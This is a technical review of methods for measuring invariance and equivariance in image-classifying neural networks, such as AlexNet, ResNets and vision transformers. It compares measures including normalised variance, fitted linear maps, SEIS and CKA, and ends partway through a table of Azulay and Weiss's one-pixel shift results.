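Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied increasingly strong transformations to ImageNet photographs and recorded the class probabilities from AlexNet and a ResNet. Both networks classified the images correctly up to a threshold that depended on the class and the transformation. Rotation usually reduced the probability of the correct class sharply, but it made almost no difference for oranges. For some symmetrical objects, the probability recovered at 180 degrees.

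They also trained a small additional network to find the largest changes of colour and geometry that AlexNet would tolerate. It found zooming out, rotations of a few degrees and slight shifts in colour. It never zoomed in strongly, which would have cut away parts of the object. These results are only a rough guide to AlexNet's limits, because such a search can miss other large changes that are also harmless.

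These results are about outputs, which can be stable even when individual units are not. If one unit responds to upright dogs, another responds to tilted dogs, and both raise the score for "dog", then tilting the dog can turn one unit off and the other on while the output stays the same.

In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016), Shang, Sohn and colleagues applied the firing-rate score to the units of classifiers. They trained networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32 × 32 photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They transformed the images with a mirror flip, a 15-degree rotation and small shifts, and averaged the scores over all filters in each layer. Scores tended to rise with depth, but not steadily. In the ImageNet network they peaked at the first, fourth and seventh convolutions, and in the CIFAR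 networks they jumped after each max-pooling layer.

Those jumps arise partly because Shang and colleagues counted a filter as firing only if it fired at the same grid position for the original and the transformed image. A shift of 3 pixels moves a feature by 3 positions before the first pooling layer, by 1.5 after it and by 0.75 after the second. Like Zeiler and Fergus's distances, the score therefore penalises early layers for features that only change position.

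Shen, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Transform-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification and Search*, applied the same score to AlexNet with larger changes: rotations of up to 45 degrees, rescaling by factors of 0.7 to 1.5, and shifts of up to a fifth of the image. They averaged the scores of the top 20% of units and found no systematic trend across AlexNet's layers. They also trained a version of AlexNet while randomly rotating, rescaling and shifting its feature maps. By this score, it had more invariant units than the ordinary version, and it classified 37.5% of heavily transformed photographs correctly, compared with 33.3% for the ordinary version.

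### Comparing two kinds of variance

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, did away with the threshold. They put a unit's responses in a table with one row for each image and one column for each transformation, and calculated three quantities:

- *Transformation variance* (TV) is the variance within each row, averaged over the rows. It shows how much the response changes when the image stays the same and the transformation varies.
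- *Sample variance* (SV) is the variance within each column, averaged over the columns. It shows how much the response changes from image to image under the same transformation.
- *Normalised variance* (NV) is TV/SV.

An NV of 0 means perfect invariance, and an NV of 1 means that transforming an image changes the response about as much as replacing it with a different image.

In the earlier example, a unit responds with 9 to a cat, 8 to the shifted cat, and 1 to a bus in either position. The row variances are 0.5 and 0, so TV is 0.25. The column variances are 32 and 24.5, so SV is 28.25. NV is about 0.009, so the unit is highly invariant to the shift. A dead unit has no variance of either kind, and Quiroga and colleagues assign it an NV of 1 by convention.

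Dividing TV by SV corrects for the scale of the responses, which varied a lot in their experiments. Both TV and SV were much lower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, and lower for handwritten digits than for photographs. For a convolutional layer, they average TV and SV over all positions in a feature map before dividing, because the ratio at a single position can be erratic.

A second version replaces each variance with the average distance d between pairs of responses in the row or column:

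ND = (average d between transformed copies of one image) / (average d between different images)

If d is the squared difference, this is the same measure as before. Other distances may suit units whose responses fall into separate clusters, because variance measures spread around a single average. One can also compare whole feature maps instead of single numbers. These comparisons take more computation, and in practice Quiroga and colleagues compare only the images they process in the same batch.

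### Layers and random starting weights

The 2023 experiments used a small convolutional classifier trained on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Training with rotated, rescaled or shifted images lowered NV, mostly in the fully connected layers.

Quiroga and colleagues also trained 30 copies of the network from different random weights. Each layer's average NV was nearly the same in all 30, but the pattern across layers changed with the dataset and the transformation. The pattern formed within the first one or two passes through the training images. After that, the early layers changed little, while the last convolutional layers and the fully connected layers mostly became more invariant.

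Thirty untrained networks also resembled each other closely, so much of the pattern in the early layers seems to come from the architecture and the images rather than from learning. The plots are better evidence for this than the accompanying statistical test. Low p-values in such a test are evidence of a difference, but Quiroga and colleagues interpreted them as a sign that the networks agreed.

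An earlier paper by the same group, *Measuring (in)variances in Convolutional Networks* (2019), compared four architectures under rotation. Without rotated training images, NV rose almost steadily with depth, so the later layers were the least invariant. With rotated images, the CIFAR-10 networks were most invariant in their early and final layers and least invariant in the middle. This conflicts with the common view that invariance increases towards the output. Invariance measured with *SEIS*, which scores whole layers, fits that view better, rising from about 0.11 in the early layers of a ResNet-18 to 0.34 in the deepest.

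Quiroga and colleagues also report that the firing-rate score failed to detect the effect of data augmentation, and that augmented networks often scored lower. That would be a serious fault, but their version differed from the original in two ways. To save memory, they set the threshold by assuming that a unit's responses follow a normal distribution, but real responses can be far from normal. Their formula for L also averages over a whole dataset instead of only the inputs that excite the unit most. If they ran it in that form, L would be close to G for almost any unit. For example, a unit that fired for 1% of the originals and for the copies of a completely different 1% would score 1, the same as a perfectly invariant unit. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that the score can detect the effect of training on transformed features.

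### Shapes from monkey experiments

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested AlexNet's units as if they were neurons. Many neurons in macaque V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway, respond to a certain curvature at a certain place on an object's outline, for example a sharp point at the upper left, and keep responding when the object moves within the receptive field. The researchers showed AlexNet the 362 white shapes from an earlier study of V4, each at most 32 pixels wide, and shifted them sideways in steps of 2 pixels.

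Their measure of translation invariance asks whether a unit *prefers the same shapes* at every position. If pᵢ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i, then

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ)

summed over all pairs of different positions. Cov is the covariance and SD the standard deviation. TI is 1 if the responses at different positions are the same apart from their overall strength, and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, a unit that responds to three shapes with 8, 4 and 0 in the middle of its field, and with 4, 2 and 0 near the edge, has a TI of 1. With a firing threshold of 5, the same unit would fire for the first shape in the middle but not near the edge, and the firing-rate score would count this as a failure.

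A unit can also fail in the opposite way, by still responding strongly but to different shapes. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, one unit in the second convolutional layer kept 87% of its maximum overall response, but its responses to individual shapes had almost no correlation with its responses to the same shapes in the middle.

TI rose clearly from layer to layer. Pospisil and colleagues left out the first layer because its fields are too small for the shapes. Only the last four layers, conv5 and the three fully connected ones, had a median TI close to or above that of 39 V4 neurons. Neurons' responses to the same shape vary somewhat between presentations, which lowers their TI, but allowing for this did not change the conclusion.

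In an untrained AlexNet, units in the fully connected layers very rarely reached the median TI of the same layers after training. Both networks have the same weight sharing and pooling, so these features don't produce units that are highly invariant to translation without training.

The units also resembled V4 neurons in their preferences. A simple model of curvature and position on the outline fitted most layers about as well as it fitted the neurons, although it fitted the neurons better after correction for noise. The best AlexNet unit predicted responses better than the curvature model for 53 of 109 neurons and worse for the other 56, but most of these differences were not significant.

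The comparison of invariance is less reliable in the deepest layers because the shapes evoke only weak responses there. Among the ten most V4-like units of each layer, the best photograph produced four to five times the response of the best shape in the first two fully connected layers, and more than eight times in the last. Preferences among these weak responses survive a shift, but this may not hold for the strong responses that matter most for classification. The test positions also differed, since the researchers had tested each neuron at only three to five places.

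### Dividing by selectivity

Pospisil and colleagues pointed out that, using the same firing-rate score, Shang and colleagues found a weak, uneven rise in invariance with depth, while Shen and colleagues found none. Such scores are hard to compare partly because they combine invariance and selectivity in a single ratio, so a change in either can change the score.

The firing-rate score has a maximum of 1/G, so changing the threshold changes the maximum even if the unit stays the same. The maximum is 100 when the threshold lets the unit fire for 1% of inputs and 10 when it lets the unit fire for 10%. Quiroga and colleagues note that the original paper gives no justification for 1%.

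The fixed rate also suits some units better than others. A unit might respond to dogs, which appear in 10% of the images, with values between 5 and 6, and to everything else with 0. The 1% threshold would then be near 5.9. If a small rotation lowers the response from 5.95 to 5.8, the unit counts as silent, although it still separates dogs from everything else perfectly.

Very selective units cause a different problem. If a rectified unit is zero for 99.5% of inputs, no threshold makes it fire for exactly 1%. The original rule then requires a threshold that gives a rate above 1%. Only a threshold below zero does this, so the unit would "fire" for every input and score 1. This hardly mattered in 2009, when the autoencoders' units rarely repeated a value exactly, but rectified units are often zero.

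NV has no threshold, but its denominator, SV, depends on the choice of images. In the 2019 paper, Quiroga and colleagues also calculated NV within each class and averaged the results. For the ResNet trained on rotated digits, NV rose from 0.70 to 0.97, although the network and the rotations were the same. SV had fallen because images of the same digit differ less than images of different digits. The researchers concluded that networks learn a separate invariance for each class, but the smaller denominator could produce the increase by itself. An NV of 0.97 means that rotating a 7 changes a typical unit's activation about as much as replacing it with another 7, so the units seem much less invariant than the 0.70 suggests.

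Pospisil and colleagues rejected an alternative to TI for a similar reason. In simulations, the alternative, unlike TI, gave higher invariance scores to units with small receptive fields or a narrow range of preferred shapes. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would also show whether a unit is robust or merely selective.

### Inputs and averages

Nearly any change to an input that drives a unit close to its maximum lowers the response, and whether the unit still fires depends on how far the maximum is above the threshold. Suppose a rotation reduces the responses of two units by 30%. If one unit's threshold is at half its maximum and the other's is at 80%, the first would fire for every rotated copy and score 100, while the second would fire for none and score 0, although the rotation affected both equally.

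The size of the transformation matters just as much. In the video test, it depends on how fast things moved in the twelfth of a second before or after the chosen frame. The low scores for 3-D rotation may be partly due to faster changes in those videos, so comparing two networks on the same videos is safer than comparing two transformations on the same network.

The choice of which units to average can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose that 20 of 100 units in one network score 80 and the rest score 10, while all 100 units in another score 40. The mean over all units is 24 for the first network and 40 for the second, but the means over the top 20% are 80 and 40 respectively. Goodfellow and colleagues used all units in their regularisation experiments and the top 20% in their comparison of autoencoder depths. Quiroga and colleagues object that nobody has shown how to choose the proportion.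 Pospisil and colleagues avoided the choice by plotting the whole distribution of TI in each layer. They found that some units in the second convolutional layer were already highly invariant, which the layer's low average would have hidden.

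## Predicting how features change: Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014

A low invariance score for a single unit shows that its response changed, but not whether the information moved to another channel or was lost. In the earlier example of two edge detectors that swap values when the image is mirrored, the information moved to another channel.

Lenc and Vedaldi tried to tell these cases apart by predicting a layer's features for the transformed image from its features for the original. If one rule gives accurate predictions for all images, and another rule leads back again, the information has only moved. (For a flip, the same rule works in both directions, because flipping twice restores the image.)

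### Fitting a linear map

Write φ(x) for the list of all of a layer's features for image x, and g for the transformation. Lenc and Vedaldi looked for a matrix A and a list of constants b such that

φ(gx) ≈ Aφ(x) + b

for every image x. Each predicted feature is then a weighted sum of the original features plus a constant.

If the features contain enough information to reconstruct the image, some rule always exists, because one can reconstruct the image, transform it, and compute the features again. The existence of a rule therefore reveals little about how the layer organises its information. Restricting the rule to weighted sums makes it more informative, because the next layer also starts by computing weighted sums and could easily use such a rule.

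The matrix is very large, however, because a layer with d features needs d² weights. Lenc and Vedaldi first worked with HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), a hand-designed representation that divides an image into cells and records the directions of the edges in each. Predicting a block of only 5 × 5 cells took about a million weights, and they had 1,000 training images, so ordinary least squares overfitted badly. Penalising large weights helped, but making the matrix *sparse* worked much better. Each predicted feature then depended on only five original features, and about 0.2% of the weights were non-zero.

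Sparsity suits the problem because the correct map is often a reordering of the features. When an image is mirrored, each HOG cell moves to the opposite side and left-leaning edges swap with right-leaning ones, so each new feature equals exactly one old feature. An exact reordering also exists for a 180° rotation, and only the sparse method of the three found it.

A second way to reduce the number of weights is to use location, since a feature at one place in the transformed image should depend only on features near the corresponding place in the original. Using only a 3 × 3 neighbourhood cut the time needed to fit a 9 × 9 block from 281 seconds to 13.

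### Undoing a transformation inside AlexNet

Flips, rotations and changes of scale treat all parts of an image alike, so in a convolutional network the map can be an extra layer. This *transformation layer* first moves the features at each position to where the transformation sends that position, rounded to the nearest grid point. It then applies the same small linear filters at every position. These filters can mix and reorder the channels.

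Lenc and Vedaldi trained such maps for the five convolutional layers of AlexNet in two ways. The first method matched the features directly, as with HOG. The second ran a transformed image through the first few layers, used the map to undo the effect of the transformation, and passed the result to the remaining layers, so that the map could be trained on the ordinary classification loss.

For vertical flips, direct matching was better up to conv2 because it needed fewer training images. From conv3 onwards, the classification loss led to far fewer wrong labels, even though the predicted features were further from the true ones. Evidently, some errors in the features affect the later layers' output much more than other errors do.

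The next table shows how often AlexNet's top prediction was wrong on transformed ImageNet photographs, with maps trained on the classification loss. On unaltered photographs, it was wrong 43% of the time.

| Position of the map | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Rescaling by √2 | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 61% | 75% |
| conv1 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| conv2 | 45% | 46% | 48% | 46% |
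| conv3 | 45% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| conv4 | 44% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| conv5 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

AlexNet classifies upside-down photographs poorly, but a linear map applied to the conv1 features restores all of the lost accuracy, and one applied at conv5 restores most of it. Most of the information is therefore still in the features, but encoded differently. The remaining errors at conv5 are harder to interpret, because the layer may have lost information or may have kept it in a form that a linear map can't recover.

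Horizontal flips hardly need a map. For rescaling, a map lowers the error rate in Lenc and Vedaldi's results from 61% to between 45% and 50%, although they wrote that rescaling hardly needs one either.

The maps are accurate enough to save computation. To estimate how far a cat's head is tilted, a program can compute the features once and use the maps to predict them for all the other angles. With conv3 features, this was more than eight times as fast as recomputing the features for each angle, and the average error was lower (11.6° against 13.3°). With conv5 features, using the maps was less accurate than recomputing (13.4° against 10.1°).

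### Counting invariant channels

A fitted map also shows which channels are invariant. Each row of the matrix holds the weights that predict one channel, and for an invariant channel nearly all the weight falls on the channel itself. Lenc and Vedaldi ranked the rows by how closely they matched this pattern and replaced the top ones with rows that copy the channel unchanged. They counted how many rows they could replace before classification became more than 5% worse than with the full map.

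| Layer | Channels | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Rescaling by √2 | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 52 (54%) | 53 (55%) | 95 (99%) | 42 (44%) |
| conv2 | 256 | 131 (51%) | 45 (18%) | 69 (27%) | 27 (11%) |
| conv3 | 384 | 238 (62%) | 132 (34%) | 295 (77%) | 120 (31%) |
| conv4 | 384 | 343 (89%) | 124 (32%) | 378 (98%) | 101 (26%) |
| conv5 | 256 | 255 (99.6%) | 47 (18%) | 252 (98%) | 56 (22%) |

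A channel can count as "invariant" here even if its response moves, because the transformation layer moves every feature to its new position before the comparison. For example, a channel is invariant if it responds to a vertical bar on the left of an image and to the same bar on the right of the mirrored image. Under Zeiler and Fergus's distances and the firing-rate scores for classifiers, such movement counts as a failure of invariance.

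The test also depends on how much the later layers use a channel. If they hardly use it, replacing its row barely affects the network's performance, whether or not the channel is invariant.

Quiroga and colleagues object that the method requires a separate optimisation, that its results are hard to interpret, and that it works only for affine transformations (shifts, rotations, flips, and changes of scale or slant) and only in layers with a spatial grid. The restriction to layers with a spatial grid is the most limiting because it excludes the fully connected layers, where a classifier might be most invariant.

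### Scoring equivariance and invariance separately

*SEIS*, from February 2026, gives a layer two scores without fitting a map for each transformation. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a set of images and their transformed copies through the network. Put the layer's responses to each set in a table, with one row for each position in the grid and one column for each channel of each image.
2. Reduce each table to its main directions, the patterns across positions that together account for 99% of the variance. This removes weak, noisy patterns that would make the next step unstable.
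3. Apply canonical correlation analysis. This finds a weighting w₁ of the first table's rows and a weighting v₁ of the second's such that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
4. Average over all r pairs, where ρᵢ is the correlation of pair i:

Equivariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ

Invariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ × |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

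The cosine is 1 if the two weightings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a transformation moves a response from position 1 to position 2. The weighting (1, 0) on the original then correlates perfectly with (0, 1) on the copy, but the two are at right angles, so this pair adds 1 to the sum for equivariance and 0 to the sum for invariance. If the response had stayed at position 1, the matching pair would have added 1 to both sums.

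(The printed formula takes the cosine after step 2, when the two weightings refer to different main directions and may not even have the same length. For the score to work as described, the calculation has to convert them back to positions first.)

The ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-100. Its invariance rose with depth from about 0.11 to 0.34, while its equivariance fell from about 0.95 in the early layers. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training images. The transformations were mild: rotations of up to 15°, shifts of up to 5% of the image, and changes of scale of up to 10%.

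Some of the rise in invariance may come from the shrinking grids, as with Shang and colleagues' firing-rate scores. A 5% shift moves a feature by 1.6 positions on a grid 32 positions wide, but by 0.2 on a grid 4 wide.

### Measuring equivariance without knowing the rule

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, October 2026) proposed two measures that neither assume nor fit a rule for how features change. Both measures rely on the fact that in an equivariant layer, the response to the original image determines the response to the transformed one, and vice versa.

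Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy, H, is the total uncertainty about a quantity. Both are in bits. If Y is the layer's response to a random image and Y′ is its response to the transformed copy, the score is

NMI = 2 I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′))

The score is 1 if each response determines the other exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance. A score of 1 means that some rule connects the two responses, but the rule could be too complicated for the next layer to use.

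Schlesinger and colleagues tested this on the horizontal Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that measures how brightness changes from left to right. A simplified version, which subtracts the left pixel from the right one in each row and averages the rows, shows what happens under rotation. Take two patches:

| | Top row | Bottom row | Original | After 180° | After 90° anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
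| Patch A | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Patch B | 0, 4 | 4, 8 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

A half turn swaps left and right, so it always flips the sign of the response, for example from 4 to −4. After a quarter turn, the filter measures what used to be the change from top to bottom. The original response of 4 doesn't determine that change, so the new response can be 0 or 4.

They computed the score exactly by using all 65,536 possible 4 × 4 images of black and white pixels. To limit the number of different outputs, they reduced each output value to one of two levels and added up the values in each quarter of the grid. The Sobel filter scored 1 for a 180° rotation and 0.195 for 90° and 270°. A Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours on all sides, scored 1 for all three rotations. Testing only whether the Sobel responses rotate with the image and keep their sign would have given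 a large error at 180°, where the filter is perfectly equivariant.

This measure doesn't work for trained networks because practically every image produces a unique response, and almost any pairing of values that never repeat looks like a perfect rule. The shuffled baseline, which pairs each response with the transformed copy of a random image, shows the problem. With coarse outputs, the Laplacian's true pairs share 7.3 bits and the shuffled pairs 0.8. Without coarsening, there are 45,707 different outputs, most of which occur only once or twice, and the shuffled pairs share 14.4 bits. The Sobel filter's score at 90° also rises from 0.195 to 0.510, although the filter and the images are the same.

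For trained networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). They calculate the dot product of the layer's responses to every pair of images and put the results in a table K, then do the same for the transformed copies to get K′. After centering both tables, they treat them as long vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them:

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖K′‖)

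If the transformation swaps two channels, the dot products stay the same. For example, (3, 1)·(2, 5) and (1, 3)·(5, 2) are both 11. Any orthogonal map, meaning a rotation or reflection of the feature space, also preserves dot products, so a layer that is equivariant through such a map scores exactly 1.

CKA can give other kinds of equivariance a low score. When the researchers randomly relabelled a filter's outputs without merging any, CKA fell close to its shuffled baseline, even though no information was lost. It worked better when they added squared combinations of the features, scoring 0.74 for the equivariant Laplacian and 0.007 for the Sobel filter at 90°. Fitted linear maps left errors of around 0.7 on the same Laplacian features, where 0 would be correct. Lenc and Vedaldi's method can therefore give a large error for a perfectly equivariant layer whose rule isn't linear.

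CKA can also miss real damage. Shrinking a feature map by dropping positions caused aliasing, which raised the true equivariance error by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, but CKA stayed at 0.999. The shuffled baseline was only about 0.07, so CKA wasn't high for every comparison. Aliasing changed each feature slightly but left the similarities between images almost unchanged.

### Equivariance that other measures miss

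Schlesinger and colleagues found that SEIS fails on steerable networks, whose design guarantees that rotating the image changes the features by a known rule. The rule mixes channels as well as moving features to new positions. SEIS compares each channel with itself, so its score wrongly indicates that the information was destroyed.

A measure based on the Lie derivative, the rate at which an output changes as a transformation begins, did even worse. Here are its results for four models that process sets of points instead of images. Lower values mean more equivariance.

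| Model | Lie-derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant by design | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated data | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotation | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The Lie-derivative measure ranked the exactly equivariant model last because it assumed the wrong rule for how the output should change. It ranked the untrained network first because that network, like the dead unit, hardly responds to its input.

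### Middle layers or final layers

Researchers disagree about where in a classifier invariance is greatest. In Lenc and Vedaldi's results, the location of the peak depends on the transformation and on whether one counts channels or takes percentages, even with one network and one measure. Bunne and colleagues read these results as showing that invariance peaks in the middle layers, and the number of channels invariant to horizontal flips does peak at conv4. But conv4 has 384 channels and conv5 only 256, and the share of channels invariant to horizontal flips rises to 99.6% at conv5. For vertical flips and 90° rotations, the share is highest at conv1.

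*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) located invariance in the final layers. Its measures average the distance between f(gx) and g·f(x), and the researcher decides in advance how g should act on the features. Kvinge and colleagues expected each channel's map in a convolutional layer to rotate with the image. They expected the last features before the classifier to stay the same, and for these they divided the distance by the average distance between different images. They also compared the class probabilities.

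Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits, and each classified more than 98% of test digits correctly. The convolutional layers did not become more equivariant during training, apart from a small jump at the start, but the last features and the class probabilities became more invariant. The researchers concluded that, unlike networks designed for rotation, these networks do not build up invariance through equivariant layers.

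This measure would miss any equivariance that works by swapping channels. In a preliminary check for this, Kvinge and colleagues looked for filters in AlexNet that were rotated copies of each other, and training did not seem to produce them. Another problem is that the measure uses cosine similarity. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* reports that cosine-based scores had a correlation of 0.63 with a layer's average activation, compared with 0.11 for scores that subtract the average first.

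The same paper allows for swaps by comparing each channel with the rotated maps of all channels and keeping the best match. In small networks trained on digits, this gave much higher scores for rotation equivariance than for invariance in the early and middle layers, so different channels did detect rotated versions of the same feature. The scores fell with depth whether or not the training digits were rotated. In networks trained on rotated digits, the scores rose again after global average pooling, which averages each feature map into a single number near the end of the network. These results support what Kvinge and colleagues found in the final layers, but not their finding that equivariance is absent earlier.

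Even for the same features, the choice of distance can change which network ranks as more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues found that their ordinary networks were less invariant than networks designed for rotation when measured by Euclidean distance, but more invariant when measured by normalised cosine similarity. On images unlike the training digits, untrained networks had the most invariant class probabilities, probably because their outputs hardly change with any input.

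At least part of the disagreement about the peak therefore comes from the measures. Lenc and Vedaldi's measure ignores the movement of features, whereas SEIS counts it against invariance. The networks also differ in their training data. None of these studies applied the rival measures to every layer of the same image classifier, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes. All of them may also overlook some early invariance. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) points out that the layers of VGG-19 around conv3_1 best predict activity in the primary visual cortex, including that of many complex cells, so one would expect some invariance in those layers too.

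### What makes networks learn equivariance

Training on transformed images has the best-supported effect. *SEIS* compares two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, one of them with small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. In the deepest layer, these raised equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41. The two properties are therefore not a strict trade-off. (The 0.28 is for what seems to be the same kind of network that scored 0.34 in the earlier experiment, so small differences between runs probably mean little.)

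The effect depends on the kind of augmentation. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* found that the middle and later layers of a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10 were more equivariant to shifts after training with random crops or RandAugment, which applies a random mix of changes. Horizontal flips made no clear difference. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, slightly lowered equivariance in the middle layers.

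Schlesinger and colleagues trained several kinds of network on six tasks, ten times each. Training on rotated data raised CKA in the final layer for most tasks, including image classification, but not for adding colour to grey photographs. They suspect colouring relies more on texture than on position.

Smaller networks also learn more equivariance. *What Affects Learned Equivariance* reports that making a network up to eight times as wide made its intermediate layers less equivariant to shifts, while the final layer stayed about as invariant. The paper suggests that a network with few channels has to use them efficiently. The result is more convincing because the paper's measure keeps the best match among all channels, which should give wider networks higher scores.

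Convolutional networks generally score higher than transformers in their intermediate layers. *SEIS* tested networks trained on ImageNet on a smaller set of ten easy classes:

| Network | Equivariance, first to last layer | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.94 to 0.51 | 0.14 at the output |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0.44 to 0.47, peaking at 0.59 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.36 to about 0.60 | 0.03 to 0.12, ending near 0.09 |

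An MLP-Mixer processes image patches without convolution or attention. The transformer's invariance is very low, at 0.03 to 0.06. These scores may not be distinguishable from chance, because Schlesinger and colleagues measured an invariance of 0.077 when they fed unrelated images to a different network. Removing or scrambling the transformer's information about patch positions lowered its average equivariance from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47.

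Low equivariance scores in the intermediate layers don't prevent invariance at the end. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance*, the vision transformer's intermediate layers were less equivariant to rotation than those of the convolutional networks, but after pooling the transformer was the most equivariant model.

The starting weights and the training objective also matter. Kvinge and colleagues trained four architectures to classify ships in overhead images, where no direction is "up". Networks that started from random weights had features more invariant to rotation, measured by Euclidean distance, than those that started from ImageNet weights. ImageNet objects are mostly upright, which may explain this. They also found that SimCLR, a training method that directly rewards similar features for an image and its altered copies, produced more invariance to mirroring than ordinary training with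 labels.

### Whether every layer has to be equivariant

The layers of an exactly equivariant network may or may not be equivariant themselves. Kvinge and colleagues give an example where they seem not to be. The first layer turns two numbers (x, y) into (2x, y), and the second turns (a, b) into (a + 2b)/4. The output is (x + y)/2, so swapping x and y doesn't change it. But the swap changes the intermediate result from (2x, y) to (2y, x), whereas swapping the entries of (2x, y) would give (y, 2x).

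A fixed rule still takes (a, b) to (2b, a/2). Under this rule, the first layer is equivariant and the second is invariant. The layers fail the test only if we require a particular rule in advance.

*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives a true counterexample. Given inputs x and y, the first layer passes on only x, and the second multiplies it by 0. The output is always 0, so it is invariant to swapping x and y. But the swap changes the first layer's output from x to y, and no rule can compute y from x. The first layer's unit is useless, and setting its weights to 0 would make every layer equivariant without changing the network's output.

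Their second case is more realistic. If every image contains a feature in both orientations, a network can detect just one orientation and still give the same answer for mirrored images. The network is then invariant on the images it encounters, although its individual layers are not.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved when layerwise equivariance must hold. Besides exact equivariance of the whole network, the theorem has two conditions:

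- *Absorption.* Transforming the input has the same effect as changing the first layer's weights, and transforming the output has the same effect as changing the last layer's weights.
- *Identifiability.* If two sets of weights compute the same function, they differ only by symmetries of the hidden layers, such as a reordering of the units. The theorem allows for inactive or duplicate units by applying this condition to the smaller network without them.

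The proof transforms the input and undoes the transformation at the output. Because the network is equivariant, it still computes the same function. By absorption, changing only the first and last layers' weights has the same effect. The original and changed weights therefore compute the same function, so by identifiability they differ only by symmetries of the hidden layers. The middle layers' weights never changed, so applying one of these symmetries before a middle layer must have the same effect as applying another one after it, which means the layer is equivariant.

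The theorem doesn't determine which rule a network will use in its hidden layers, or how training leads to it. It also covers only exact equivariance, which trained networks rarely achieve. Identifiability is the most restrictive condition. Mathematicians have proved it for fully connected networks with certain smooth nonlinearities, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), but the question remains open for ordinary attention layers and for deep networks with rectification. The theorem therefore hasn't been shown to apply to AlexNet, VGG or the ResNets, which all use rectification. It also doesn't cover the shortcut connections in ResNets.

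Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the role of the nonlinearity with small fully connected classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. During the second half of training, they penalised differences between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. They then fitted a linear map to each layer, much as Lenc and Vedaldi had done, and measured its relative error on random noise images. With tanh after the first layer, the error was 0.077. With GELU, a smooth relative of rectification, it was 0.19, but it fell to 0.064 after the next set of weights. GELU satisfies σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, so the next layer can recover a value exactly by subtracting the outputs of two units with opposite weights. The equivariance then becomes linear only after two sets of weights. For upside-down images, for which training did not penalise differences in output, the errors were between 0.38 and 0.56.

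For rectified networks, Bökman and Kahl rely on the conjecture that ordinary training on data with a symmetry leads to weights close to those of a network with equivariant layers. Rectification limits the rules for how features change to reordering units and rescaling them by positive factors. As evidence, they trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for giving different outputs to mirrored images, and nearly every filter in its first layer was either symmetric or had a mirrored counterpart. A second VGG-11, trained with flipped copies of the images but no penalty, had a similar but less exact structure.

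They also mirrored all the filters of an ImageNet ResNet-50, reordered its channels to match the original, and averaged the two sets of weights. This damaged the network less than averaging two separately trained ResNet-50s, which suggests that the mirrored network was already close to a reordering of the original.

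## Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer: Azulay and Weiss, 2018

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that moving a photograph by a single pixel, which a person would not notice, can change the label a modern classifier gives it. They found that convolution and pooling often fail to prevent this, although researchers commonly assumed that these operations make a classifier respond the same way wherever a pattern appears, as Fukushima designed the neocognitron to do. Training on random crops often fails to prevent it too, even though developers usually train this way and the crops present each photograph at many positions and sizes.

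### The one-pixel tests

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras, on 1,000 photographs. They made pairs of nearly identical images in four ways:

- *Crop.* Cut a random square out of the photograph, then cut a second square one pixel further along the diagonal.
- *Black background.* Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it somewhere on a black 224 × 224 image, then move it by one pixel.
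- *Filled background.* Do the same, but fill the surroundings with a blend of nearby pixels.
- *Rescaling.* Leave the shrunken photograph in place and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 × 100 to 101 × 101.

The table shows how often the top answer changed for five of the networks.

| Network | Library | Crop | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
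| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
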